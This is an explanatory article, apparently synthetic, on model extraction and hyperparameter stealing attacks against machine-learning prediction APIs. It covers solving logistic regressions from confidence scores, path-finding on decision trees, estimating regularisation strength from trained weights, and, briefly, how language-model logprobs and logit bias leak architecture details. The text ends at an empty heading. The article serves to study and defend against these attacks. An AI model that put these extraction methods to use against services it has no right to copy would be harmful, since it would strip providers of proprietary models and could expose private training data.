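# Model extraction and hyperparameter stealing attacks on machine learning APIs, and their relation to logit leakage in language models

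## What a prediction API returns and what can be stolen through it

Model extraction, or model stealing, means using a machine-learning model's answers to queries to work out its parameters or build a copy of its behaviour. The target is usually a model that a company keeps on its own servers and sells access to. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek published an early attack on linear classifiers in 2005, but most of the work dates from 2016 or later. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2022) reviews more than 100 papers on attacks and defences. Since 2024 the targets have included commercial language models, whose token probabilities have revealed design details that the companies had kept secret.

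### Parameters, hyperparameters and the black box

In this literature, a model is a function f that takes an input x, such as an email, and gives an output f(x), such as the class "spam". The function depends on a set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a training algorithm adjusts until the outputs fit a collection of examples. A linear regression multiplies each feature of the input by its own weight and adds up the results, which is written w·x. A neural network stacks many such steps in layers, with a non-linear operation after each, and may have billions of weights.

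Training also needs settings that it does not itself learn in this way. These are the hyperparameters, and the number of layers in a network is one. Another comes from the quantity that many training algorithms minimise:

L(w) + λR(w)

Here L measures the model's error on the training examples, R penalises large weights to keep the model from fitting noise in the data (regularisation), and the hyperparameter λ sets the balance between the two. Wang and Gong's *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning* (2018) explains that developers often find λ by cross-validation. They train the model repeatedly with different values, each time holding back part of the data as a test, and keep the value that does best. Finding λ therefore takes far more computing than training the model once λ is known, and a company may have a proprietary method for the search. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction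 of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) reports that for neural networks, the search for a good architecture and settings often costs more than the final training run. That run cost about $61,000 for one Google model with 340 million parameters.

Companies protect this investment by keeping the model behind an API (application programming interface), through which a customer's program sends inputs and receives outputs. A query is one request and its answer. A customer with black-box access sees only the answers. White-box access includes knowledge of the model's architecture and parameters, and grey-box access is anything in between. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reported that Amazon's and Google's prediction services offered only black-box access at the time, and that Google let a model's owner charge other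 users at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries.

A black-box API hides the model's parameters, but it computes every answer from them, so every answer is evidence about them. The quality of that evidence depends heavily on the form of the answer.

### Logits, softmax and logprobs

Before choosing a class, a classifier usually computes a logit for each one, which is a raw score that can be any positive or negative number. A language model works the same way, but its classes are tokens (words or pieces of words) and it chooses the next one. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*), so it computes about 100,000 logits for every token it writes.

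The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. For logits z₁, z₂, … it raises e to the power of each and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The results are all positive and sum to one. Language model APIs usually report the natural logarithm of the probability, called the logprob, which is zero when a token is certain and more negative the less likely the token is. The following calculation uses three classes with logits of 2, 1 and 0.

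| | Class A | Class B | Class C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Exponential | 7.389 | 2.718 | 1.000 | 11.107 |
| Probability | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.000 |
| Logprob | −0.408 | −1.408 | −2.408 | |

Adding 5 to every logit gives 7, 6 and 5 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because each exponential and their sum grow by the same factor, e⁵, which cancels. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 does change the probabilities, to about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) describes the effect of adding a constant geometrically. If each list of logits is a point in space, adding the same number to every logit moves the point along a diagonal line, and softmax gives every point on that line the same probabilities.

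This loss is small for an attacker. A logprob is the logit minus a number that is the same for every class, here 2.408, so the gaps between logprobs equal the gaps between logits. An attacker who has all the logprobs therefore knows all the logits except for one unknown constant. Subtracting the average from each list removes that constant, and both the logits and the logprobs in the table become 1, 0 and −1.

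Developers can use these numbers to judge how confident a model is in its answer. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a tutorial for Google's Gemini models, has the model classify the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot." The sample output gives "Neutral" a logprob of −0.0214, or a probability of about 98%, with "Positive" at −4.8219 (0.8%) and "Negative" at −5.6293 (0.4%). A program can accept an answer this confident and send less certain ones to a human. Providers have been reluctant to switch logprobs off partly because they are useful in this way.

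### The ladder of API outputs

Jagielski and colleagues sort APIs by how much each answer contains. The table applies their levels to the three-class example.

| Level of output | Answer in the example |
|---|---|
| Label only | A |
| Label and score | A: 0.665 |
| Top-k scores (k = 2) | A: 0.665, B: 0.245 |
| All probabilities | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| All logits | 2, 1, 0 |

An attacker can generally do more with each step up, but the steps differ greatly in size. The first, from labels to scores, is large because a score shifts with almost any change to the input, while a label changes only when the input crosses the border between two classes. The last step adds only the common constant. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) assumes an attacker who gets only labels, on the grounds that this case is more realistic as well as harder.

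How much more an API reveals by returning all probabilities instead of the top k depends on the number of classes. With three classes and k = 2, it reveals nothing more, because the customer can subtract the top two probabilities from 1 to get the third. With 100,000 tokens and k = 20, the customer knows only that each of the other 99,980 tokens is individually no more likely than the twentieth.

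In 2016, the prediction services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision scores along with the label, and Tramèr and colleagues used such scores to solve for the parameters of several kinds of model. Language-model APIs return less detail. Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model whose API returned the complete logits. They found APIs that returned top-k logprobs and often offered a logit bias, an option that lets the user add a number to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax. The bias is meant for banning or favouring particular words, but it also gives the user some control over which tokens reach the top k.

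Logprobs and logit bias are both still available in late 2026. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* lists up to 20 logprobs per token position and a logit bias between −100 and 100, though support differs between models, particularly the newer reasoning models. Google's limit in the 2025 tutorial was also 20 logprobs.

An API that returns only text is roughly the label-only case, except that language models usually draw the next token at random according to the probabilities. A user can therefore estimate those probabilities by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often each token appears. The estimates are decent for common tokens but very poor for rare ones, because a token with a probability of one in a million appears about once in a million tries.

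Even a short list of logits can reveal more than the answer to a question. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three open vision-language models and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture contained a blue sphere. They then trained linear classifiers to predict other facts about the picture from the logits of the first token. The "Yes" and "No" logits alone mainly revealed information relevant to the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the image. With more of the top logits, the classifiers could also predict the sphere's size and material, which the question had not mentioned. The leaked facts concern the input, not the model's weights, so this is not model extraction. But it suggests that a provider cannot judge what an output discloses from what the customer asked for.

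Customers also receive information beyond tokens and logprobs. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of language models as a service, lists embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) and response times among the things an interface exposes. Most attacks on parameters use only the answers, not the response times.

### What an attacker may want

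The target model is the model under attack, and a substitute model is one that an attacker trains on the target's answers. Two common measures of a substitute are accuracy, the share of inputs on which it gives the true answer, and fidelity, the share on which it gives the target's answer, right or wrong.

Suppose a spam filter classifies 90 of 100 emails correctly. A copy that also gets 90 right has the same accuracy, but its fidelity could be from 80%, if its ten mistakes fall on different emails, to 100%, if they fall on the same ones. A copy that got every email right would have 100% accuracy but only 90% fidelity. So when the target is imperfect, the two aims conflict, and an attacker has to decide which one matters.

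Fidelity also depends on the inputs used for the comparison. Tramèr and colleagues measured disagreement on both ordinary test data and inputs drawn uniformly at random, since a copy may match the target on realistic inputs but differ on others. The strictest version, which Jagielski and colleagues call functionally equivalent extraction, requires agreement on every possible input. Carlini and colleagues use "fidelity" in this strict sense.

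For many neural networks, no set of queries can reveal the exact parameters, because different parameters can produce the same function. For example, the common ReLU activation passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Doubling all the weights and the bias going into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights going out leaves the network's function unchanged. Reordering the neurons in a layer also makes no difference. Queries can therefore identify at most a family of equivalent networks, so claims of "exact" recovery for neural networks generally mean exact up to changes of this sort. A logistic regression, which has a single layer of weights, does not have this problem.

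An attacker may also want only a single number, such as the value of λ or the width of a language model, rather than a copy of the model. Success is then easy to measure as the difference between the stolen value and the true one. For any of these goals, the effort an attack takes is usually measured by its query budget, the number of queries it needs. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend dividing this by the number of parameters when comparing attacks on models of different sizes.

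An attacker's goal depends on the motive, which the literature mostly divides into theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants to use the model without paying for it. At $0.50 per 1,000 queries, a 10,000-query attack costs $5, so it saves money for anyone who expects to need more than 10,000 predictions, ignoring the cost of building and running the copy. For this purpose, the copy only needs to be accurate. Wang and Gong describe a variant in which a customer saves on training fees by having the service tune λ on a small sample of the data, stealing the value, and reusing it on the full set.

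In reconnaissance, an attacker copies a model to prepare another attack. A spammer with a copy of the filter can test messages against it in private until one gets through, then send that one. This works only where the copy and the target fail on the same messages, so fidelity matters much more than accuracy. A copy can also help an attacker learn about the training data, such as whether it included a particular person's record, because many attacks of that kind work better with white-box access.

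An attacker may also want trade secrets, and may not need a working copy of the model to get them. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size and architecture, citing competition and safety, as Carlini and colleagues note. The safety concern is that a model is easier to attack when more is known about it. A rival might learn something from the width alone, since width tends to increase with the total number of parameters.

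### Rank and singular values

Whether a set of answers is enough to work out the unknowns depends on how many of the answers are independent. Ten queries that all amount to the same equation are worth one. Linear algebra has a measure for this, the rank of a matrix: the largest number of rows of which none is a combination of the others. (Counting columns gives the same number.) Take a matrix whose rows are three answers, each with three numbers:

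| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

The third row is the sum of the first two, so the rank is 2. Geometrically, the three rows are points in three-dimensional space that lie on one plane through the origin. Further answers from the same source would also lie on that plane, so the rank would stay at 2 however many an attacker collected. The logits of a language model behave the same way on a much larger scale, so an attacker can learn the model's width from their rank.

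Real outputs contain rounding errors, which can change the rank. If the last entry is 3.01 instead of 3, the third row is no longer exactly the sum of the others, and the rank rises to 3. Singular values make it possible to discount such small errors. Any matrix is equivalent to a rotation, then a stretch along perpendicular directions, then another rotation, and the singular values are the amounts of stretch. The rank equals the number of singular values above zero. The singular values are about 4.12, 1.03 and 0 for the original matrix, and the error changes only the last noticeably, to about 0.002.

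The third value is no longer zero, but it is about 440 times smaller than the second, while the second is only 4 times smaller than the first. Carlini and colleagues use this gap to estimate the rank. They sort the singular values from largest to smallest, find where the ratio between neighbours is greatest, and count the values before that drop. The method works less well when the real signal in some direction is about as weak as the noise, because the drop is then less clear.

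## Solving for a model's parameters from its confidence scores, 2005 to 2016

How many independent answers an attacker needs depends on what each answer contains. The earliest of these attacks had only labels to work with.

### A linear classifier from labels alone

A linear classifier compares the weighted sum of an input's features, w·x, with a threshold. Many spam filters work this way, and a spammer who knows the weights knows which words to change. Earlier researchers had assumed the spammer knew them. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how much a spammer could find out by sending test messages and seeing which the filter blocked.

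For numerical features, their method starts from one input that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. The attacker changes the first into the second, one feature at a time, until the label flips. The feature that flipped it must have a non-zero weight. A binary search on that feature finds a point almost exactly on the border between the two classes. The attacker then changes that feature by one unit and measures how far each other feature must change to bring the input back to the border, a distance that is smaller for features with larger weights.

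A classifier with weights (2, −1) and an offset of 0.5 labels an input positive when 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 is above zero. With x₂ at 0, the border lies at x₁ = −0.25. Lowering x₁ by one unit, to −1.25, brings the total to −2, and lowering x₂ to −2 brings it back to zero. A two-unit change in x₂ offsets a one-unit change in x₁, so the second weight is half the size of the first. The weights have opposite signs because both features moved in the same direction.

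An attacker can learn only these ratios from labels, because a model with weights of (4, −2) and an offset of 1 would give every input the same label as the original model does. The search is also slow, because each label only halves the interval in which the border can lie. Finding the border to six decimal places within a range of length 1 takes about 20 queries, and the attacker has to repeat the search for every feature.

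Most spam filters of the time used features that were 1 if a word was present and 0 if it was absent, so there were no values in between to search. For such features, Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so an efficient method for all cases probably does not exist. But a spammer only needs a message that gets through with few changes, not the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek's procedure starts from a message that passes and moves it towards the original spam, undoing changes or replacing two changes with one, as long as the filter still lets it through. The result has at most twice the minimum number of changes needed to get through.

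They tested this on two filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With 23,000 dictionary words to try, the median attack took 261,000 queries on one filter and 119,000 on the other. With only the 1,000 most common words, it took 25,000 and 10,000 queries. The median result was within 17% of the fewest possible changes. These figures exclude the 16% of runs on the first filter and 28% on the second that failed at the start because no permitted change flipped the label.

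The paper ended with open questions, including when an attacker could reverse-engineer a function that returns a number, such as a car insurance rate. By 2016, prediction services returned numbers with almost every answer.

### One equation per score

Logistic regression is a linear classifier that also reports a probability. It computes z = w·x + β, where β is the offset, and returns

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

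An attacker who sees p can undo the last step, because z = ln(p / (1 − p)). Each answer therefore gives an equation,

w·x + β = ln(p / (1 − p))

in which the attacker knows x and p, and only the weights and the offset are unknown. With d features there are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 independent queries are both necessary and sufficient. Tramèr and colleagues call this an equation-solving attack.

Three queries are enough for the classifier above:

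| Query (x₁, x₂) | Score p | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | β = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + β = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + β = −0.5 |

The solution is w = (2, −1) and β = 0.5, including the scale, which could not be determined from labels. A third query at (2, 0) instead of (0, 1) would have left w₂ unknown, because its equation, 2w₁ + β = 4.5, follows from the first two.

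Tramèr and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each of their two-class datasets and extracted it with d + 1 queries. The copies gave the same label as the target on every tested input, and their probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than $0.10 at Google's minimum price. Because the inputs do not depend on earlier answers, an attacker can send them all in one batch.

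The number of predictions needed also doesn't depend on how much data the model was trained on. A customer could have a service train a model on a huge dataset and then copy it after d + 1 predictions, which is a problem for a provider that hopes to recover the cost of training through prediction fees. Wang and Gong later used parameters stolen this way to steal λ.

### Several classes and small neural networks

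A softmax regression with c classes has a weight vector and an offset for each class, or c(d + 1) parameters. The probabilities depend on these non-linearly, so Tramèr and colleagues solved the equations numerically. The attacker starts with a guess at the parameters, computes the probabilities it implies for the queried inputs, measures how far these are from the target's answers, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the gap. This is ordinary training, except that the copy learns from the target's probabilities instead of true labels. Adding a regularisation term gives the loss (the measure of error) a single minimum, so the search cannot get stuck in a wrong one.

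Softmax models can be solved more directly, because the gaps between logprobs equal the gaps between logits, which are linear in the parameters. In principle, d + 1 independent queries are therefore enough to determine every difference between the classes' weights, and the probabilities depend only on these differences. (The 2024 attacks on language models exploit the same linearity in the last layer.) The numerical method uses more queries, but it also works where the gaps between logprobs are not linear, as in one-vs-rest regression, which trains a separate two-class model for each class and then rescales the results to sum to one.

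The attack also works on neural networks. The researchers trained both kinds of regression and a network with one hidden layer of 20 nodes to predict the race of people in census records from 105 features. Each regression has 5 × 106 = 530 parameters, and the network has 2,225. The table's third column gives agreement with the target on held-out records, and the fourth gives agreement on inputs drawn uniformly at random.

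| Target | Queries | Agreement, test data | Agreement, random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression, 530 unknowns | 265 | 99.96% | 99.75% |
| | 530 | 100% | 100% |
| Neural network, 2,225 unknowns | 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| | 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| | 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| | 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

One query per parameter was enough for the softmax regression, and the calculation took about three seconds on a laptop. The network needed five queries per parameter to match its target nearly as closely. Its loss can have several local minima, and the search may settle in one that does not match the target exactly. Across all the multiclass datasets, an average of about 54,100 queries produced networks that agreed with their targets on every tested input, though this does not show that the attack recovered the weights.

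These results assume that the attacker knows what type of model to solve for. An attacker who doesn't know could always use a large neural network, which can imitate almost any smooth function. Tested on the softmax regression, a network with 1,000 hidden nodes agreed with the target on 99.5% of inputs. That may be good enough for an attacker, but the copy was less accurate than one made by solving for the correct model type, and it took ten times as many queries.

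The stolen parameters can also expose the training data. Earlier researchers had reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model by searching for the image that the model most confidently assigned to each person. Through an API, this took about 20,600 queries per face, or around 800,000 for all 40 people in the dataset. Tramèr and colleagues first extracted the model with 41,216 queries, then ran the search on their copy. They recovered faces that looked the same as those from the original model, using about a twentieth of the queries needed for all 40 people. Kernel logistic regression, a less common type of model, leaks training data more directly because it stores some of its training examples among its parameters. Solving the equations for one such model, trained on handwritten digits, produced images that resembled the stored digits, although no prediction service offered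 kernel logistic regression at the time.

### Finding the paths of a decision tree

Equation solving fails on decision trees. A tree applies a series of tests to the input, such as whether the size is above 40, and each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds the prediction. Every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same label and score, so the score does not vary smoothly with the input and cannot be used to write equations for the thresholds.

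The score is useful in another way. If each leaf has a different combination of label and score, that combination identifies the leaf, and the attacker can tell when a change in the input has sent it down a different path. Tramèr and colleagues built their path-finding attack on this, and explain it with a small tree that uses size (from 0 to 100) and colour. Suppose that a red item of size 50 ends in leaf 2. The attacker then proceeds as follows:

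1. Keep the colour red and set the size to 0 and then to 100. These inputs end in leaves 1 and 5, so the tree must split on size somewhere along the way.
2. Use binary search to find where the leaf changes. The thresholds turn out to be 40 and 60, so leaf 2 covers red items with sizes above 40 and up to 60.
3. Keep the size at 50 and try every other colour, to find which colours lead to leaf 2 and which lead elsewhere.
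4. Repeat from an input in each newly discovered leaf, until no unvisited leaves remain.

If every leaf has a unique identifier and no interval is narrower than the precision of the search, this recovers the whole tree. But the attacker has to test every feature at every leaf, and each test may involve many thresholds, so in the worst case the number of queries grows with the square of the number of leaves. Oliynyk and colleagues give a figure of 66 to 317 queries per parameter, which makes this the least efficient of the attacks they compare.

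BigML's API gave attackers a shortcut because it accepted incomplete queries, in which the customer leaves some features blank. When the tree reached a split on a missing feature, it stopped and returned the prediction stored at that point, and the response also listed the feature. An attacker could send an empty query to learn which feature the first split used, find its threshold, and work down the tree level by level. According to the survey, this reduced the number of queries to between 44 and 91 per parameter.

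The researchers tried both versions on eight trees that BigML users had made public, which they downloaded and queried on their own machines. Both versions perfectly recovered the four trees whose leaves had unique or nearly unique identifiers. The largest of these, which predicts a US state from tax records, has 318 leaves and took 101,057 queries with complete inputs but 29,609 with incomplete ones. Duplicate identifiers affected the version with complete inputs more. On a tree that predicts how people like their steak, which has 193 leaves but only 28 distinct identifiers, it reached only some of the leaves, and its copy matched the original on 92% of the test data. The version with incomplete inputs still copied the tree perfectly.

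A recent repeat of the attack suggests that it depends heavily on confidence scores and incomplete queries. Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026), in *TrEEStealer*, trained ten trees on BigML with its default settings and ran the published code against them using only plain predictions and complete queries. The copies of the eight classification trees agreed with their targets on between 54% and 95% of the data. The other two trees predict a number, which can itself identify the leaf. The attack copied one of them perfectly and reached the one-hour time limit on the other. Adding confidence scores improved the results considerably, and incomplete queries improved them further.

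### The attacks on Amazon and BigML

The earlier targets ran on the researchers' own machines. For the online tests, Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's services, then attacked them through the ordinary prediction interface. They stole nothing from other customers, and they told the affected companies about the attacks in February 2016. In each of the following attacks, the copy agreed with the target on every tested input.

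| Service | Model | Data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 s |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Income of adults | 1,485 | 149 s |
| BigML | Decision tree | German credit records | 1,150 | 631 s |
| BigML | Decision tree | Steak survey | 4,013 | 2,088 s |

At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, the first attack cost $0.07 and the second $0.15. Most of the attack time was spent waiting for the services to reply. The researchers set up the German credit decision tree as a black box in one BigML account and extracted it using another, as a paying customer might.

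The digits model was easy to extract because the researchers had switched off Amazon's processing of numerical features. By default, Amazon transformed a customer's inputs before passing them to the regression. It turned a categorical feature with k possible values into k yes-or-no features (one-hot encoding). It divided each numerical feature into ranges that held equal shares of the training data, and recorded only which range a value fell into (quantile binning). An attacker has to reproduce these steps before writing down any equations, but Amazon's documentation only partly covered them. The researchers found no mention in it of one-hot encoding or how missing values were handled.

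They filled the gaps by guessing and checking, which they call extract-and-test. They assumed a particular design, extracted a model on that assumption, and compared its predictions with Amazon's on fresh inputs. A wrong assumption shows up as disagreement. The same answers can serve to test many assumptions, so a wrong guess need not cost any further queries. In this way they concluded that Amazon used softmax rather than one-vs-rest regression for several classes, and that it did not create extra features to mark missing values. BigML did the opposite on both counts. Amazon's documentation bears out the first conclusion: AWS's *Learning Algorithm* gives multinomial logistic regression, another name for softmax regression, as the method for multiclass models. (Amazon no longer accepts new users for the service.)

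The borders of the numerical ranges depend on the training data, so no documentation could have listed them. Because each range has its own weight, the researchers could find the borders by varying one feature at a time and noting where the score jumped. The borders also show how the values in a private dataset are distributed. Amazon's treatment of missing values simplified the algebra, because the service set every term for an omitted feature to zero. A query with only one feature filled in therefore gave an equation with a single unknown weight.

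### Rounding the scores or leaving them out

A service could make its scores less precise. In the small example, rounding to two decimals gives scores of 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, and solving the same three equations gives weights of about (1.95, −0.98) and an offset of 0.49. The weights and offset all shrink by a similar proportion, so the border between the classes hardly moves, and the copy would give nearly every input the right label.

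Rounding loses more information about z when a score is close to 0 or 1. A rounded score of 0.50 means z is within about 0.02 of zero, while 0.99 is consistent with any z from about 4.2 to 5.3. An attacker can choose inputs with scores near 0.5, or send more queries than there are unknowns so that the errors partly cancel.

Tramèr and colleagues measured how rounding the confidence scores affected the attacks. For softmax regressions, rounding to four or five decimals made no difference, and BigML was already rounding to five. Rounding to two or three decimals made the copies worse, but they were still much better than copies made from labels alone. Attacks on trees were more sensitive to rounding, because it gives different leaves the same score. Rounding to three or four decimals badly weakened the attack on most of the classification trees, though for two of them it took rounding to two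 decimals. Rounding did not protect trees that predict a number, since the prediction still identified the leaf.

If a service returns no scores, an attacker has only labels to work with, as the spammer did in 2005. Lowd and Meek's border-search method still works on two-class linear models, but it takes about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as equation solving. For other models, the researchers trained a copy on the target's labels for random inputs, then queried the target near the copy's own border, where the copy was least certain and a label was most likely to correct it. They then retrained the copy with the new labels added. This adaptive retraining also took fewer queries than border search on linear models when a near-perfect copy was enough. The table compares average query counts. The network's label-only figure is for training on random inputs, because choosing them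 adaptively hardly helped.

| Target | Queries with scores | Queries with labels only | Agreement from labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | 41 | 827 | over 99% |
| Softmax regression | 260 | 26,000 | over 99.9% |
| Network with 20 hidden nodes | 5,410 | 108,200 | 99.2% on test data |

Removing the scores made extraction up to 100 times more expensive but did not prevent it. At $0.50 per 1,000 queries, 26,000 queries cost $13, which would not deter anyone with a serious use for the model. Extracting the network would cost about $54, and the researchers doubted that copying it would still be cheaper than paying for legitimate use. They did not test extraction of decision trees from labels alone.

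They also considered differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much a model can depend on any one person's record. This protects the training data but not the parameters. For example, a training method that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero is perfectly private in this sense, but an attacker could still recover those weights.

### BigML's reply

*Wired* reported on the research in September 2016, and BigML responded on its blog the same month. In the post, *Hype or Reality?*, Atakan Cetinsoy argued that the results were mostly obvious and posed no threat to BigML's platform. Any model that answers questions can label data, and anyone with enough labelled data can train an approximate copy. Someone who looked up enough air fares could reproduce an airline's pricing in the same way, whatever software the airline used.

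Thomas Ristenpart, one of the researchers, partly agreed, telling Quartz for *Stealing an AI algorithm and its underlying data* that the idea was "blatantly obvious" in hindsight. But the airline example describes an approximate copy made from a lot of data, and the surprising part of the paper is how little data an exact copy can take. The post conceded that learning a tree exactly was academically interesting, but it did not address solving a logistic regression from d + 1 scores, which is the simplest attack in the paper and needs the fewest queries.

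BigML had a good case that extraction did not harm its own business. Owners could already download their models, the company did not charge them for predictions, and no BigML user was charging anyone else. The only black-box models on the platform were the ones the researchers had put there. Cetinsoy conceded that the work might matter for Amazon and Microsoft, which did charge for predictions. But the reply treats extraction only as a way to avoid fees. It does not address a spammer who wants to get past a filter, or the recovery of faces from a stolen model, where the harm does not depend on whether the owner sells predictions.

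In the post, the company suggested that an owner who did want to sell predictions could make copying prohibitively expensive by raising the price. This works against an attacker with a small budget, but it does not change the incentive for a heavy user, because the price of honest use rises by the same proportion. Extracting the German credit tree costs as much as 1,150 predictions at any price. The company also said that it could easily detect and slow down systematic searches of the input space. That is plausible for path-finding, which sends long runs of inputs that differ in one feature, but much less plausible for logistic regression, where a few dozen realistic inputs are enough if they are independent.

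BigML's strongest technical point concerned random forests, which combine the predictions of many trees. Path-finding does not work on them, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that such models would resist extraction better, though they had not tried. The point has mostly held up. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) made exact copies of random forests in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, but their attack needs an API that answers each query with the nearest input that would have received a different label. APIs that return only predictions and scores do not provide this, though some services may come to offer such explanations because regulators increasingly want automated decisions explained.

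The post compared extraction to breaking the copy protection on software, which society deters mainly through the law. It reported no known major lawsuit over a stolen model and predicted that the law would develop as machine learning spread. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (2023) drew on more than 1.7 million queries to leading prediction services between 2020 and 2022, and found that the services were still significantly vulnerable.

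## Stealing the regularisation setting of a trained model, 2018

The setting λ controls how heavily training penalises large weights. It affects a trained model's predictions only through the model's weights, so an API's answers give no direct evidence about λ. Anyone who has the weights has indirect evidence, and in 2018 Wang and Gong showed that this is often enough to calculate λ almost exactly.

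### What the attacker has to know

λ is worth stealing because of the cost of cross-validation. With ten candidate values and five held-back portions of the data, it takes 50 training runs, plus one more to produce the final model.

Wang and Gong assume an attacker who has the training data and knows the learning algorithm, including the exact loss and penalty. Their attacker knows this because they are a customer of a training service, who uploads the data and picks the algorithm. The service finds λ, trains the model and doesn't disclose the value it used. The attacker also needs the model's weights. BigML let customers download them. Amazon did not, but an attacker could first extract them by equation solving.

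### Setting the gradient to zero

Training searches for the weights that minimise L(w) + λR(w), the loss plus λ times the penalty. At a smooth minimum the objective has zero slope in every direction. The list of slopes, one for each weight, is the gradient. If b is the gradient of the loss and a is the gradient of the penalty, then at the trained weights

b + λa = 0

The attacker can calculate b from the training data and the weights, and a from the weights alone, which leaves λ as the only unknown. Each weight supplies its own equation and so its own estimate, −bᵢ/aᵢ. At an exact minimum these estimates all agree. Real training usually stops slightly short of one, so they differ a little, and Wang and Gong combine them by least squares:

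λ̂ = −(aᵀa)⁻¹aᵀb

Here aᵀb is the sum of the products of the matching entries of a and b. The formula averages the separate estimates, weighting each in proportion to aᵢ².

Ridge regression, which is linear regression with the sum of the squared weights as its penalty (an L2 penalty), gives a small example. Suppose there are two training examples, with inputs 1 and 2 and targets 2 and 4, and the model has a single weight. The objective is

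(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)² + λw²

A weight of 2 would fit the data perfectly, but the penalty lowers it. Half the gradient is 5w − 10 + λw, which is zero when w = 10/(5 + λ). With λ = 1, the trained weight is 10/6, or about 1.667. An attacker who sees this weight calculates a = 10/6 and b = 5 × 10/6 − 10 = −10/6 (leaving out the factor of 2 that both share), and the formula gives exactly λ = 1.

If the attacker has only a rounded weight of 1.7, then b = −1.5 and the estimate of λ is 1.5/1.7, or about 0.88. A 2% error in the weight thus causes a 12% error in λ.

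Wang and Gong prove two theorems about this. The first is that the attack recovers λ exactly when the weights are an exact minimum of the objective. The proof substitutes −λa for b in the formula, after which aᵀa cancels and λ remains. The second theorem covers weights that are off by a small amount Δw from the nearest minimum w*. The error in the estimate is then

λ̂ − λ = Δwᵀ∇λ̂(w*) + O(‖Δw‖²)

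where ∇λ̂(w*) measures how fast the estimate changes as the weights move away from the minimum. For small deviations the last term is negligible, and the error grows in proportion to the deviation. In the example the estimate works out as 10/w − 5, which has a slope of −3.6 at the true weight. A deviation of 1/30 should lower the estimate by 0.12, and the actual drop is 0.118.

The same approach works for objectives with several penalties. Elastic net regression, for example, has two, each with its own λ. The vector a becomes a matrix with one column per penalty, and the formula gives both values of λ at once. The approach also works for kernel models, which have a coefficient for each training example instead of a weight for each feature.

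### Points without a derivative

Some objectives, such as those with an L1 penalty, have corners where the slope is undefined. The L1 penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values, so it has a corner wherever a weight is zero, and L1 training tends to set many weights to exactly zero. Wang and Gong leave out the equations for those weights and use the rest, for which the slope of the penalty is +1 or −1. One non-zero weight is enough to estimate λ. If λ is so large that every weight is zero, the attack fails because no equations are left, but such a model is also useless.

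The loss function of a support vector machine, a type of classifier, can have corners. In the usual version, a training example adds to the loss unless it lies on the correct side of the boundary between classes by at least a set margin. The corner is at exactly that margin, and Wang and Gong leave out the examples that lie there.

Leaving out an example at the margin is riskier than leaving out a zero weight. The remaining equations of an L1 model still hold exactly, but an example at the margin can affect all the weights, so omitting it can introduce an error into every equation. In the extreme case, λ cannot be recovered. With one training example, of input 1 and label +1, the loss is max(0, 1 − w). Adding λw² gives a trained weight of exactly 1 for every positive λ up to 0.5, so an attacker cannot tell from the weight which of those values was used. Real datasets usually have many examples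 inside the margin, and in the experiments the attack still estimated λ accurately for support vector machines.

### Results on six datasets

The researchers used three regression datasets and three classification datasets. The smallest had 100 records with 4 features, the largest had 45,210 records with 16, and the most features in any dataset was 529. They trained ridge regression, logistic regression, support vector machines and several other kinds of model with λ set to powers of ten from 0.001 to 1,000, then estimated each λ from the model's weights.

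For the regression algorithms, the estimates were off by less than one part in 10,000. Ridge regression and its kernel version gave the smallest errors. Both have an exact formula for the best weights, while other algorithms approach the minimum step by step and stop near it. When the researchers shifted one weight of a ridge regression, the error in λ grew linearly at first and then quadratically, in line with the second theorem.

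"Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning" also tests the attack without access to the weights, on one regression dataset and one classification dataset. The attack first extracts the weights by equation solving, which is precise enough to still allow an accurate estimate of the regularisation hyperparameter λ.

The attack also worked on neural networks with one hidden layer, though these were far smaller than modern networks. Every weight in such a network gives an equation containing the same λ, so the researchers used only the weights of the final layer.

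### Train, steal, retrain

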